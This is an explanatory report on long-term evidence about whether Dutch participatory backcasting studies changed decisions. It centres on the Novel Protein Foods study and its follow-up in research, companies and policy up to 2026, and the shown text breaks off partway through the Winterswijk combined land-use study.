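# Long-term evidence on whether backcasting studies changed decisions

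## What backcasting is and how its effects can be traced

Backcasting is a method of long-term planning in which people describe a future they want, then work back to the steps that could bring it about. Forecasting instead starts from present conditions and trends and works forward to the future they make likely. Planners took up backcasting in the 1970s for energy supply and have since applied it to transport, farming, food, water and whole regions, often with horizons of 40 or 50 years. For most studies with horizons that long, it is too early to know whether the desired future arrived. Researchers can check sooner whether a study led to anything after it ended, such as funded research, lasting networks, products or policy, or left mostly reports.

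Few people have followed up backcasting studies over the long term. For the doctoral thesis *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Delft University of Technology, 2007), Quist followed up three Dutch studies that had ended between 1996 and 2000. Earlier evaluators had mostly examined how the workshops went or what participants learned in the short term. The longest follow-up he reported among these earlier evaluations was three years, in Coenen's evaluation of a group of Dutch studies.

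### From energy planning to stakeholder workshops

Quist distinguishes between work on likely, possible and desirable futures. Forecasters study likely futures by extrapolating from past data, which works well over short periods and in stable, well-defined systems such as an existing market. Scenario writers, such as those at the oil company Shell, usually explore possible futures. Backcasting starts from a desirable future, so somebody has to choose the goal openly and defend the choice.

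The American energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed the idea behind backcasting in 1976 as another way of planning electricity supply. Energy planners at the time extended existing trends, predicted rapidly rising consumption, and looked to large fossil and nuclear plants to meet it. Lovins thought that future demand depended mainly on current policy decisions. If so, a demand forecast partly reflects choices that governments could still change, and it makes more sense to describe one or more desirable energy futures and ask which policies would lead to them. He called this "backwards-looking analysis". John Robinson, a researcher in Canada, coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and turned the idea into a six-step procedure. In the central step, the analyst modelled the economy in the end year and derived a matching scenario of energy demand. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different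 futures were and what each would mean socially, environmentally and politically, rather than to produce blueprints.

In this early form, backcasting was desk work for governments. Swedish researchers then applied it to sustainability in general. One of them, Dreborg, argued in 1996 that forecasts are based on dominant trends and are therefore unlikely to produce solutions that break with them. He recommended backcasting for complex, persistent problems that require major change, when dominant trends are part of the problem, markets fail to deal with side effects, and the time horizon is long enough for slow alternatives to mature. Höjer and Mattsson, also in Sweden, saw the two methods as complementary. They proposed forecasting first and, if the forecast missed the target, working back from the target and using models to test the route. Dreborg wanted a wide range of social groups to take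 part, but the Swedish studies that Quist surveyed were still done largely by experts.

Backcasting changed in the Netherlands in the early 1990s, when companies, officials, researchers and public interest groups began to do the work together in what is called participatory backcasting. The participants from outside research have interests at stake and hold knowledge, money and authority that the researchers lack. Organisers also began to expect more from a study. "Future visions alone are not enough", wrote Vergragt and Van der Wel in 1998; a study also had to produce an operational plan for the present. An analysis for a ministry succeeds if it informs a decision, but a participatory study that promises action can be judged by whether anybody acted, which is a harder test.

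*Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, published in 2016 by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), covers 15 cases from a 2011 international workshop on backcasting that PBL helped to organise. The studies differed strongly in how much weight they gave to consultation and to numbers, although the reviewers found both essential in every case. Quist uses the term "backcasting experiment" only for studies with stakeholder participation. He means a social experiment, a place for trying things out, and none of the studies had a control group.

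### Five steps, with meat as the example

*Past and future backcasting* (Quist and Vergragt, 2006) proposed a common framework for backcasting studies, and the thesis builds on that article to set out five steps. Quist illustrated these steps with a study of meat alternatives in a 2007 lecture, *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations*.

Backcasting begins with problem orientation, in which participants examine the present system, identify what is unsustainable about it, and agree on the norms that a better one must meet. For Dutch food, the problems included pesticides, energy use, greenhouse horticulture and meat. Participants then develop a vision of the desired future that is specific enough to work from, such as one in which foods made from plant or microbial protein have replaced 40% of meat by 2040.

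In the third step, backward analysis, participants imagine that it is 2040 and the vision has come true, then ask what must have changed and whose cooperation it took. The meat study sorted these changes into culture, structure and technology. Consumers would have to accept the new foods and give meat a different place in their meals; the livestock sector would have to shrink while a new industry grew; food technologists would need knowledge they did not yet have. In the fourth step, elaboration, researchers test the vision for environmental gain, cost and consumer appeal, and the group draws up an action agenda, which in the meat study ranged from basic research and product development to consumer marketing and legislation. In the last step, embedding, the organisers try to get ministries, companies and research institutes to adopt that agenda.

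In practice, groups return to earlier steps, and participants leave while others join. Quist acknowledges that the third step, the backward analysis that gives backcasting its name, is the least developed and formalised part of the approach. Two of the four approaches he compared had a separate step for it, but neither had clear methods for carrying it out. Practitioners have also had trouble with embedding. Quist writes that researchers in one European project on households thought it so difficult that they left it out of their method, although his table of the project's steps ends with it.

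### The STD programme

Two of the three studies that Quist followed up belonged to the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development (STD) programme, which introduced participatory backcasting to the Netherlands. The programme grew out of concern among staff at the Ministry of the Environment, who had read the United Nations' 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development. Leo Jansen initiated the programme and was its first director, and he and Philip Vergragt developed much of its thinking together. Five ministries backed it. It started in January 1993 with a small office outside the government, commissioned most of its research from other organisations, and ran until 2001. Public money paid for most of the work, and companies contributed to some of the studies.

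Its goal was a twentyfold improvement in environmental efficiency within about 50 years. The number comes from the identity I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact (I) equals population (P) times affluence per person (A) times the impact of producing and consuming one unit of affluence (T). If world population doubles, average affluence rises fivefold and total impact must fall by half, then ½ = 2 × 5 × T, so T has to drop to one twentieth of its present value. Existing Dutch policy promised an improvement by a factor of two to five over 5 to 15 years. Jansen later told Quist that the twenty was partly a metaphor for the size of the change, and scholars disputed both the factor and how to measure it, but the goal did rule out small improvements.

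The organisers fixed the factor of twenty, the long horizon and the focus on human needs before any study began, and got key people in the ministries and some leading companies to approve them. Participants in a study could shape the vision but not these terms. Twelve studies ran in the first period, up to 1997, and four more followed. They dealt with food, mobility, housing, water and chemistry, and their subjects included underground freight transport, hydrogen fuel cells and washing clothes.

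The programme is useful here because its organisers wanted to show decision-makers that such technologies were feasible and to get pioneers in science and industry working on them. Their seven-step version of the method ended with cooperation agreements between participants and the implementation of a research agenda. If backcasting can change what organisations do, the effects should be visible in a programme like this one, which had money and the support of ministries, and included follow-up among its stated aims. A book published in 2000 described the programme as fairly successful at finding alternatives and setting research agendas, but Jansen and Vergragt were among its authors.

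The third study came from the SusHouse project (Strategies towards the Sustainable Household), an academic offshoot of the STD programme. The European Union funded SusHouse from 1998 to 2000. Its researchers used similar methods in several countries to study nutrition, clothing care and shelter.

### How far an effect can reach

Every completed study produces a report, so a report is not evidence of influence. Learning among the participants is some evidence. Quist focuses on higher-order learning, meaning a change in how people define a problem, which solutions they accept, or how they rank competing aims. He calls it joint learning when a whole group shifts in the same direction. An outsider can establish either mainly by asking participants, who may overstate the change when they recall it.

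Networks and money are easier to check because they leave budgets, contracts and names. For example, people from different organisations may form an alliance, apply for funds and start a research programme or a pilot. The next level is a decision by an organisation or a government, such as a company launching a product, a province adding a new kind of land use to its plans, or a ministry changing a rule. The last level is change in a whole system, such as a country changing how it produces and eats protein. The levels need not follow in order. For example, a research council can fund a programme even if nobody on its board has changed their mind about meat.

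Quist places system change 40 to 50 years after a study and does not test for it. He does not expect any vision to come true exactly as described, or think it has to, as long as it helped bring about a more sustainable system. He looks for activity between the study and system change, and classifies it by how closely it is connected to the study. Follow-up continues the study directly and involves some of the same people. Spin-off is only partly influenced by the study, for instance because someone borrowed an element of it.

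Much of this activity takes place in a niche, a small protected setting such as a pilot or a research programme, where people try out a new practice and accept higher costs and early problems before it has to compete on ordinary terms. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011), a later journal article, is subtitled "from vision to niche", which fairly describes how far the successful studies had got. Institutionalisation is the stage beyond the niche, when a new practice becomes accepted as normal or enters rules and plans. Quist looks mainly for changed rules, but he also records institutional resistance, where established interests and the organisations behind them hold a change back.

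It is hard to establish how far a backcasting study caused a later event, and whether the event would have happened anyway. This becomes harder the further the event is from the study. A research programme that the same people set up on the same subject a year later is easy to trace to the study. By the time a supermarket stocks a new product, food scares, prices, competitors and fashions will also have played a part. Quist therefore separated internal factors, which belong to the study itself, from external ones, and checked each case against a list of external factors: crises, shifts in demand, technical breakthroughs, the arrival or departure of major players, new practices in established organisations, and developments abroad.

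### Quist's follow-up of three studies

Quist chose his cases from about 25 Dutch studies that had used participatory backcasting on sustainability problems. They came from the STD programme, from SusHouse and related work, from a national project on long-term climate options, and from an agricultural research organisation. A study qualified if it had run to its planned end, used explicit visions of the future, involved at least three of the four social groups described below, and left enough sources to work with. He then wanted studies that had ended at least five years earlier and that differed in how much effect they had had.

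His overview grades the candidate studies by their follow-up, from a minus sign to three plus signs. The grades were provisional, and half of those for the STD programme's first twelve studies carry a question mark. He chose the only two studies with three pluses. One was on Novel Protein Foods, the meat alternatives in the example above (the protein study). The other was on Multiple Sustainable Land-use, which combined farming with nature, water and recreation in the Winterswijk region (the Winterswijk study). He added a study with a minus, Sustainable Household Nutrition from the SusHouse project (the household study). He needed clear successes and a clear failure because he wanted to learn what helps and what hinders, so this sample cannot show how often backcasting studies succeed. All three cases concern food and farming, so that knowledge of one would help with the others.

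Quist used three groups of indicators for the years after each study. The first covers networks. He adapted a theory of industrial networks that normally starts from a company, starting instead from an activity such as a research programme. He asked who carried it out, what money and other resources they had gathered for it, and how they were connected to the original study. This let him treat a ministry's campaign or a vegetarian society's event in the same way as a company's product development. The second group covers whether people in the later activity still shared the vision of the future, whether it guided their direction and actions, how they had changed it, and which rival visions they faced. The third covers institutionalisation and resistance to it. The indicators are qualitative, and Quist used documents and what people told him to judge whether something was present, or whether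 it was high, moderate or low.

He searched for effects in four domains: research, business, government and the public. The last includes public interest groups, the wider public and the general media, but he counted trade journals with the trades they serve. He covered all four because a narrower search could misjudge a study's effects. Studies run by academics can easily lead to more academic work, so looking only at research would overrate them, while looking only for legislation would miss a new product.

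The evidence comes from project documents, later reports, websites and interviews. The thesis lists 30 interviews: twelve for the protein study, ten for the Winterswijk study and eight for the household study, one of them in writing. Quist asked what had gone well and badly, what people and their organisations had learned, which activities had followed, who had started and paid for them, and which outside events had mattered. For the protein study he interviewed Jansen and the project manager, as well as people at the food companies Unilever and DSM, at research councils and at the Dutch vegetarian society. Some interviewees were therefore describing the results of their own work. Quist had also been a junior member of the protein team and had run the household study.

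The dates of the interviews show how much time had really passed.

| Study | Period | Interviews | Time since the study ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein study | 1993–1996 | November 2004 to January 2005 | about 8 years |
| Winterswijk study | 1994–1997 | August to November 2005 | about 8 years |
| Household study | 1998–2000 | March to May 2005, with one written reply in December | about 5 years |

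The "10 years" in the thesis's subtitle is therefore a round number. The abstract of *Backcasting for a sustainable future* gives the interval as "seven to ten years after completion", but the household study fits only the range given in the body of the thesis, five to ten years. Quist kept checking websites and government papers until late 2006, so a few observations on the protein study date from almost a decade after it ended. The household study had about three years less than the other two to produce effects, and it had produced the least.

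## Meat alternatives in the Netherlands: the Novel Protein Foods study

In June 1992 Jansen and Vergragt listed meat-like products as a possible topic in their proposal for the STD programme. They had in mind a protein food that people would willingly buy instead of meat and that did far less damage to the environment, such as meat grown from animal tissue in a laboratory. The Dutch livestock industry caused heavy pollution, especially from manure, and used land at home and abroad to grow fodder. Yet the country's food research agenda did not include alternatives to meat. Unilever had taken part in a failed attempt to sell textured soy protein in the late 1960s, which left it with a low opinion of the subject.

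A small market for meat alternatives already existed, and supermarkets were beginning to stock them. Concern about animal welfare and outbreaks of livestock disease drove some of its growth. Environmental groups mostly told people to eat less meat and showed little interest in substitutes. Because the market was growing before the study began, its later growth does little to show whether the study had any effect.

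### From a disputed topic to a research project

Late in 1992 the Ministry of Agriculture agreed to act as lead ministry. The National Council for Agricultural Research (NRLO), an advisory body of prominent people from food research and industry, had strongly supported this. Some ministry officials objected, as did a group within the council that wanted research on making livestock farming more profitable and none on alternative proteins. The objectors gave way after long discussions and a change of name from "alternative protein sources" to "Novel Protein Foods". Hans Linsen, a member of the council, told Quist that the new name sounded more neutral. It was easier to accept because it no longer implied an alternative to meat, but it did not resolve the disagreement about livestock farming.

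In early 1993 Jansen and a senior member of the council's staff interviewed scientists, Linsen, and research managers at Unilever and at Gist-brocades, a Dutch biotechnology company. The interviewees met in April and backed a feasibility study, which the consultants Arthur D. Little carried out. These early conversations shaped the plan, which looked much like a company's product development programme, with a lot of attention to costs and markets. Public interest groups joined only when the main project began in 1994.

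Arthur D. Little's consultants identified 15 categories of technology and protein source, ranging from textured vegetable protein, which was already on sale, to proteins that chemists would build from scratch. Nearly all were expected to bring large environmental gains, but they differed widely in maturity, development cost and chance of success. The consultants proposed a two-year project costing 3 to 3.5 million guilders (€1.4 to €1.6 million).

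The Ministry of Economic Affairs would pay only if companies did too. Gist-brocades agreed quickly, while Unilever's research arm took more persuading. Linsen, a former director of Unilever Research in the Netherlands, became project manager and drew on his contacts in food research and business. Three ministries and two companies paid for the project, and nine research groups attended the first meeting in June 1994. Most of the research began only towards the end of that year because the formal contracts were delayed. Avebe, a cooperative that makes potato starch, later helped pay for the last part.

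### Seven options and a 40% target

The food technologists worked out which products a manufacturer might make from each protein source, but did not make any food themselves. Economists and environmental researchers compared the possibilities with pork. The team soon dropped protein synthesis and tissue culture, including the laboratory meat in the 1992 proposal, because of their energy needs and early stage of development. It then dropped seaweed and fungi other than moulds, which left plants, moulds and single-celled organisms. From these the technologists defined 18 options, including sauces, drinks and a biscuit-like product. They kept the seven that seemed most likely to replace meat, all based on three types of ingredient: one like minced meat, one fibrous, and one fermented and similar to tempeh. The protein sources included peas, lupins, lucerne and moulds.

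The team also turned the general idea into a vision in which Novel Protein Foods would replace 5% of Dutch meat by 2005 and nearly 40% by 2035. (Quist's 2007 lecture gives 2040 for the 40%, but his thesis gives 2035.) The larger figure came from a trend analysis combined with consumer research. Experts expected processed meat, such as sausages, mince and the meat in ready meals, to grow from 45% to 75% of the market over 40 years, while steaks and similar cuts shrank from 55% to 25%. The researchers thought that the new foods, if they were as good as meat, could replace half of the processed meat, or 37.5% of the market, but none of the steaks.

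The 40% was therefore an estimate of potential. It depended on a large shift towards processed food and on products as good as meat, which nobody had yet made. This is also why the team stopped treating the new foods as imitation meat and began treating them as ingredients for burgers, pizzas and soups. Many participants did not believe the new foods would reach 40% by 2035, at least without exceptional government support, but they strongly agreed that the foods would easily reach 5% in the short term.

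The project team did the backward analysis late, after a mid-term review in June 1995. It asked researchers for data to help trace a route back from the vision, and drew up two routes to the same future. Quist concluded that the routes came partly from working backwards and partly from ordinary projection, and that nobody could separate the two in hindsight. This weakens any claim that backcasting in particular produced what came later. A well-funded feasibility project with an ambitious target and the same participants might have had much the same results.

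The researchers finished in April 1996. They calculated that the seven foods would have an environmental burden 10 to 30 times lower than that of pork, a range that includes the programme's goal of a twentyfold improvement. They judged large-scale introduction feasible, provided that someone funded much new research. Their action agenda had seven groups of activities, including measures to help the new sector grow and the meat sector shrink. In the study's last months, Linsen and his team spent much of their time finding people to take up parts of this agenda.

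### What the participants learned

The debate took place mainly in three consumer workshops between December 1994 and late 1995. The participants came from food companies such as Nutricia, Sara Lee and Campina, the supermarket chain Albert Heijn, ministries, research institutes, and consumer and environmental groups. They discussed the project's interim results and wider questions such as genetic modification and world food supply, and ended with a statement of what they agreed and disagreed about.

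Anne Loeber evaluated the study in late 1996 and analysed it again at greater length in 2004. She found that the project team made only limited use of what people said in the workshops, because the organisers cared more about winning participants' commitment. Some participants wanted to discuss eating less meat or acting against the meat sector directly. The project's fixed objectives left no room for this, and Loeber concluded that those objectives had restricted joint learning. She made a similar criticism of how the organisers used the advisory group, which included the consumer association and the farmers' union. The organisers mostly used it to inform these bodies about results and seldom took up their comments. The companies that paid, by contrast, could talk to Linsen directly.

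Jansen and Linsen largely accepted this. Both told Quist that the study should have had a broader dialogue and more time for debate, and the STD programme's organisers allowed for that in some of their other studies. But the same strictness kept nine research groups working on comparable products with the same assumptions, and it produced figures that companies and research funders could use.

Loeber and Quist did find that some people had changed their minds. Dutch food technologists had mostly thought of the environmental impact of food as a matter for farmers. Van Boekel, a food researcher at Wageningen University, told Quist that the study had made them more aware of the role of processing. He also said that they came to see alternative proteins as a promising research subject, where they had previously seen no opportunities. Quist counts both as higher-order learning. Linsen thought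 the study had also helped food companies see that they could contribute to sustainability, and Loeber reported something similar.

Van Boekel was recalling the project about eight years later, as a researcher whose field had gained from it. Loeber's first evaluation came within months of the project's end, so fading memory was not a problem, but it was too early to show whether anyone's views had lasted. Van Boekel most valued that the project "brought together a number of people who saw opportunities", which is easier to verify. Some of those people later applied for funding together.

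### Profetas, the research programme that followed

Their largest success was Profetas, short for Protein Foods, Environment, Technology and Society. It ran from late 1999 to October 2004 and consisted of 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects at three universities and several research institutes. Nearly 50 people studied whether a partial move from animal to plant protein in rich countries would be more sustainable, technically feasible and socially desirable.

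Profetas cost about 3 million guilders, or roughly €1.4 million. The board of NWO, the Dutch research council, gave 1.1 million guilders. The social science council MaG and the technology foundation STW together gave a similar amount, and the Ministry of Agriculture gave 400,000. Five companies and a publicly supported food research institute contributed 300,000 between them, about a tenth of the total. The companies were Unilever, DSM (which had taken over Gist-brocades), the meat producer Boekos, the agricultural cooperative Cebeco and the flavour manufacturer Quest.

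The money originated in a 1995 decision by the NWO board to start a multidisciplinary programme on some environmental issue, not in the protein study. The board consulted a small group of prominent scientists, including the chair of the STD programme, about the subject. The group suggested building on the STD programme's first results, including those on protein foods. NWO then invited two research schools to prepare a proposal on nutrition. Some of the Wageningen scientists who helped to write it were already working on Novel Protein Foods. The proposal went through several rounds of review and revision before the funders approved it in early 1999. Linsen later chaired the Profetas programme committee.

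This is good evidence that the study affected what the money was spent on. The same people carried the subject from one project to the other, and the interviews and documents agree about how they did it. It is much weaker evidence that the study increased total research on sustainability, because NWO would probably have paid for another environmental programme if nobody had proposed protein. The timing also helped a great deal, because the board was looking for a topic just as the study was producing results, and a member of the STD programme was in the room.

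When the researchers took over the vision, they dropped the 40% target, widened the subject to world protein supply, water and energy, and narrowed the technical work to a single crop, the green pea. These changes attracted more research groups but suited companies less well. Staff at DSM told Quist that the results were too fundamental for product development, and Unilever was not keen on peas, partly because no large international supplier of pea protein was involved. MaG and STW had incompatible rules, so the programme had to run as two parts, one on society and the economy and the other on technology and consumers. Linsen, Jansen and Aiking, who was one of the programme's leading researchers, thought that outsiders had too little say in it. Van Boekel disagreed and pointed to the money from companies and the ministry as a sign of strong support.

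Profetas produced scientific knowledge, models and product concepts. In 2006, Aiking and colleagues summed up its message for consumers as a rule of thirds, under which people would eat a third less protein, get another third from plants, and get the rest from animals raised on extensive farms. Some workshop participants had wanted to discuss a similar idea a decade earlier.

Quist also looked for links between the study and other research. An earlier evaluation had suggested that Novel Protein Foods were a theme at a national food research institute, but a scientist told him that the institute's related protein work had nothing to do with the study. At Wageningen, a project on new protein foods had switched to replacing fishmeal in fish farming and milk in veal calves' diets, because its researchers found it hard to get consumers to accept meat alternatives. Quist found no substantial multidisciplinary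 academic research on the subject abroad, and attempts to organise an international conference attracted little interest.

### Companies and the market

DSM came closest to selling a product traceable to the study. Gist-brocades had helped pay for the study, and in 1997, just after DSM took it over, Gist-brocades began a joint project with Boekos and the research organisation TNO on a food ingredient made from mould protein. Boekos had heard about the study in early 1996. A government innovation programme paid for most of the research, and DSM then continued product development with a manufacturer further down the supply chain.

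DSM postponed the launch at the end of 2004. Dutch supermarkets had started a price war a year earlier, and meat had become so cheap that a new ingredient could hardly compete with it. DSM's managers had also begun to put more weight on short-term profit, and European rules on novel foods made development slower and more expensive. Consumers still could not buy the ingredient after seven years of work, a government subsidy and support from two of the companies that the study had reached.

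Three of the five companies in Profetas left before it ended. A larger food group bought Boekos in 2001 and stopped all its non-meat activities. Cebeco withdrew from food processing. Quest sold its protein business to the Irish company Kerry Ingredients, which did not stay in the programme. None left because of the research findings. Boekos was the most serious loss, because it was then the main Dutch producer of meat alternatives and had used the study's ideas more widely than any other company. It had developed products, joined DSM's project and helped to write two unsuccessful funding proposals, one on sustainable kitchens and food chains and one on household appliances for cooking the new foods.

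Several other companies were active in these years. Avebe tried to extract protein from grass and lucerne but gave up in 2002. The caterer Sodexho, a wholesaler and the producer Schouten Europe tested meat alternatives in canteens, partly with public money. An entrepreneur who saw an opening for vegetarian food in the mid-1990s founded the brand Planet Green in 1997. He or she got it into most Dutch supermarkets but had to sell it during the price war. Quist counts Planet Green as spin-off, but he also reports that small producers of vegetarian food generally worked without regard to Novel Protein Foods.

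### Who deserves the credit for Valess?

In February 2005 the Dutch dairy cooperative Campina launched Valess, a meat alternative made from milk protein. Its €3 million advertising campaign, the company's most expensive until then, was aimed at people who were not vegetarians. Campina had not taken part in Profetas, but Quist lists the development and launch of Valess among the follow-up and spin-off of the Novel Protein Foods study, under activities by people who had not actively taken part in it. This listing alone does not establish that the study deserves credit for Valess.

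| What would have to be true | What Quist found |
|---|---|
| People behind Valess knew about the study or Profetas. | Campina took part in the first consumer workshop in December 1994. Quist does not say whether anyone who attended later worked on Valess. |
| That knowledge influenced Campina's decision. | Van Boekel thought that the knowledge built up through Profetas was probably a reason for Campina's interest. Quist looked for a connection with the study and could not confirm one. |
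| Campina would otherwise have launched nothing, or launched it later. | An independent Dutch cook invented the product and sold Campina his patent. Consumption of meat alternatives was already growing by 10 to 15% a year. |
| Valess is the kind of food that the study aimed for. | It contains milk and egg protein. The study's vision was of protein from non-animal sources with a twentieth of the environmental burden of pork. |

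The dates allow for some influence. Campina's researchers worked on Valess for about four years before the launch, so they must have started around 2001, when Profetas was under way and known in the Dutch food industry. Otherwise, the case for influence depends on the opinion of Van Boekel, who worked at one of the universities in Profetas. Quist's chapter on the protein study relies on press reports and Van Boekel for its account of Valess and cites no interview with anyone at Campina. The people who bought the patent could have explained why they did so, and a business plan from 2001 might have mentioned Profetas, or only the market figures.

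On this evidence, the study may have made it a little easier for a dairy company to take meat alternatives seriously, but nobody has shown that it did more. The cook's invention and a growing market are enough to explain the launch of Valess. Even if Campina got the idea from the study, Valess does not fit the study's vision, because selling more of it increases demand for milk. DSM's ingredient does fit the vision, and its origin in the study is well documented, but it had not reached the shops by the time Quist finished his research.

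### Ministries and public interest groups

The officials responsible for products and consumption at the Ministry of the Environment were interested in the study but found its results too academic and elaborate for policy. They wanted to know how to get people to produce and eat more meat alternatives in the next few years, while the study offered a vision for 2035. In 1999 consultants advised them to stimulate demand, improve the image of the products and deal with environmentalists' objections to genetic modification. The ministry then paid for symposiums and for a public day on vegetarian food in 2004, organised talks about genetic modification, and put meat alternatives on the agenda of its regular meetings with the food sector.

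The study therefore had a modest influence on policy, through officials who kept its subject but dropped its time horizon. They changed no major rules. The work also depended on one part of one ministry, and in 2001 the government moved food policy to the Ministry of Agriculture. According to Quist, meat alternatives for people were neglected from then on.

The Ministry of Agriculture had paid for the feasibility study and contributed to Profetas. By 2004 an official there told Quist that Novel Protein Foods had received enough support and that the market could do the rest. Quist attributes this partly to the ministry's growing awareness that the new foods might compete with meat, an economically important product, and treats it as institutional resistance. The minister confirmed the position in October 2006, telling parliament in response to the Profetas results that the government could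 not dictate a change in the protein people ate. The ministry remained interested in new proteins for animal feed. Governments had banned animal protein from feed because of mad cow disease, and Dutch livestock farming had become more dependent on soy.

The officials' argument about the market was partly sound, since companies are better placed than ministries to develop products. But in the same years, two of the companies most interested in meat alternatives had either changed owners or postponed a launch. Research councils, ministries and subsidy programmes had provided nearly all the money for research after the study. In 2006, Quist could not say whether the networks around Profetas would survive without this funding.

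Public interest groups took up the subject to varying degrees. The Dutch vegetarian union welcomed any meat alternative and ran the public day that the environment ministry helped fund. Most environmental groups preferred organic meat and disliked industrial food. Loeber found a direct effect on one environmental organisation, which gave more attention to meat alternatives after taking part in the workshops. It later became part of Milieu Centraal, a body that gives consumers information about the environment. The effect was small, but Milieu Centraal was still covering meat alternatives when Quist did his research, after Boekos's entire programme had ended.

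### The targets and Dutch protein policy in 2026

The Netherlands missed the first target, which participants had thought easy. In the mid-2000s meat alternatives had a share below 5%, even including older products such as tofu and soy burgers, which the study had not counted as Novel Protein Foods.

The 40% target for 2035 did not look absurd then. A 2.5% share growing by 10 to 15% a year would reach 40% in 20 to 29 years. The growth has not lasted. Late in 2025, Green Queen's *Dutch Meat Consumption Falls to Lowest Levels on Record* reported that purchases of meat alternatives in the Netherlands had fallen by 7%. Purchases fell even though 11 retailers had promised a year earlier to make 50% of the protein they sold plant-based by 2025 and 60% by 2030.

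Meat consumption has declined slowly. *Vleesconsumptie per hoofd van de bevolking in Nederland, 2005-2024* (Dagevos, Verhoog and colleagues, 2025), written for the animal welfare group Wakker Dier, estimates it from slaughter and trade statistics. It puts consumption per person at 76.7 kg in 2005, 79.2 kg in 2009 and 74.4 kg in 2024, a fall of 3% over the whole period. These figures are carcass weight, which includes bone. People ate less pork and beef but more poultry.

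Newer figures are lower, partly because the researchers have revised their numbers. Nieuws.nl's *Nederlanders eten minder vlees* (2026) gives 67.3 kg for 2025. According to Hart van Nederland's *We aten vorig jaar opnieuw minder vlees*, that is 1.5 kg less than the year before and corresponds to about 33.7 kg of meat actually eaten. The revised figure for 2024 must therefore be 68.8 kg, compared with 74.4 kg in Dagevos and colleagues. Comparing the new figure for 2025 with the old one for 2005 gives a fall of 12%, but more than half of that comes from the revision. If consumption kept falling by 1.5 kg a year, it would be 15 kg lower by 2035, or 22% below the present level. That would still be short of replacing 40% of meat, and some of the fall would come from people simply eating less.

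The Dutch government now has its own target of equal amounts of animal and plant protein in the national diet by 2030. The Ministry of Agriculture, which withdrew its support in 2006, now pays for regular measurements of the balance, most recently *Eiwitmonitor 2025* (Onwezen, Dwyer and colleagues, 2026). According to *Protein transition stalls at 39%* (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, 2026), people in the Netherlands ate 63.1 grams of protein a day in 2025, of which 24.6 grams, or 39%, came from plants. That share has barely changed since 2023. It isn't comparable with the study's 40%, because it includes protein from bread and other traditional plant foods.

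In Wageningen University & Research's *Protein transition stalls* (2026), Onwezen says that consumers increasingly accept plant-based proteins as normal. This is what Quist means by institutionalisation, and it would bring the Netherlands closer to the culture the study described, if not to its numbers. However, any of the food scares, new products, climate policies and campaigns of the thirty years since the study could also have changed people's minds.

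It is not established that the officials who set the 2030 target drew on the protein study or on Profetas. Quist's observations end in late 2006, just after the responsible ministry declined to steer what people ate. Showing a link would require a document that cites the earlier work, or people who took part in it and later advised the government. Similar aims are not enough, because concern about climate change and animal welfare could have led a government to the same target without the study.

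## Combined land use in Winterswijk: a regional study that entered local plans

The other STD study in Quist's follow-up, on combined land use, took place in Winterswijk, a region of small fields and livestock farms in the east of the Netherlands. Unlike launching a new food, which a company can do by itself, combining land uses across a region requires farmers, water managers and planning authorities to cooperate. Any effect of the study should therefore be visible in local plans, in payments to farmers and on particular fields.

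### Several uses for the same land

Dutch farmers had spent more than a century making their farms larger, more specialised and more productive. This had caused pollution, a loss of wildlife and the deterioration of old landscapes. By the late 1990s farming itself contributed less than 4% of GDP, although farmers still managed 60% of the country's surface. Policymakers mostly kept different land uses apart, with intensive farming in some places and nature in others. Environmental groups wanted less intensive, organic farming.

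Supporters of a third approach, Multiple Sustainable Land-use, start from a region and look for ways in which each part of it can serve several functions. Under combined land use, one field might produce fodder, shelter wild plants and collect water for a water company, and the farmer would earn something from each. This differs from adding a sideline to a farm, such as a campsite or cheese-making. Quist lists two expected gains, a higher income per hectare and an environmental burden spread over more functions. Spreading the burden is partly a matter of accounting, because dividing the same pollution among more products doesn't reduce it, so the concept also required cleaner farming. Quist thought it suited areas where several users compete for the same land, but did not see it as the future of all Dutch agriculture.

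The idea came out of a workshop in January 1994, where twenty senior people from food research, industry, retail and the ministries discussed sustainable food. They arrived at four options, including genetically modified plants and sealed, emission-free greenhouses. Oskar de Kuijer, the STD programme's staff member for nutrition, argued that the programme should also study an open system such as combined land use. This had the tactical advantage of letting the programme appeal to supporters of both advanced technology and more natural farming.

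### Why the researchers chose Winterswijk

In 1995 a feasibility study compared the Flevoland polders with Winterswijk. The polders had arable and dairy farms on reclaimed land. In Winterswijk, intensive livestock farming had polluted the air and water with nitrogen and left phosphate in the soil, and the groundwater level had fallen. The researchers held two rounds of interviews with regional authorities, farmers' unions, companies and nature organisations in both regions.

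They chose Winterswijk because people there were enthusiastic and ambitious about combining functions and already had a platform for discussing it. This platform, WCL Winterswijk, represented farming, nature and other interests in a region that the government had designated a "valuable man-made landscape". Choosing a cooperative region made sense for a pilot, but it also makes the study's effects harder to isolate, since the region might have moved towards combined land use anyway.

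Combined land use had already started in Winterswijk. *Beheersplan voor het beheers- en reservaatsgebied Winterswijk-Oost* (Gedeputeerde Staten van Gelderland, 1990), the provincial executive's management plan for the eastern part of the area, took effect in July 1990, more than three years before the STD programme began its work on food. It provided for management agreements with farmers and payments to them. Those agreements combined farming only with nature, while the study added water, energy and recreation and planned for the region as a whole.

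### From interviews to maps

The Ministry of Agriculture at first resisted a larger project, but the STD programme's steering committee approved it in October 1995. Early in 1996 the project team held eight interviews with senior people from organisations in the region about their present and future goals. These goals included solving local environmental problems, keeping agriculture going, attracting visitors, and producing water and energy.

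Environmental biologists at Leiden University added these goals together and compared them with the physical characteristics of the land. They then mapped the possible uses of each part of the region. The maps showed that all the goals would fit in more than one arrangement. Much of the area could combine five to ten functions, such as pasture, woodland, water conservation, recreation and energy production.

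This was a good way to deal with competing claims, because the organisations could see that one group could gain without another losing. But the maps showed only what was physically possible, not whether a particular farmer would agree, who owned the water under a field, or who would pay. Several of the later projects failed on these points.

In April 1996 the team went back to ask for comments and money. The province of Gelderland, the energy company Nuon, the regional water company, several nature organisations and the local branch of Rabobank were willing to contribute. Meanwhile, agricultural researchers designed seven types of farm with at least three functions each, and later narrowed these to three types. The first combined nature and water production with food and recreation. The second was a country estate that maintained a small-scale landscape and received visitors. The third was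 a large pig farm that would use its animals' heat and turn their manure into fertiliser to send to the regions that grew its fodder.

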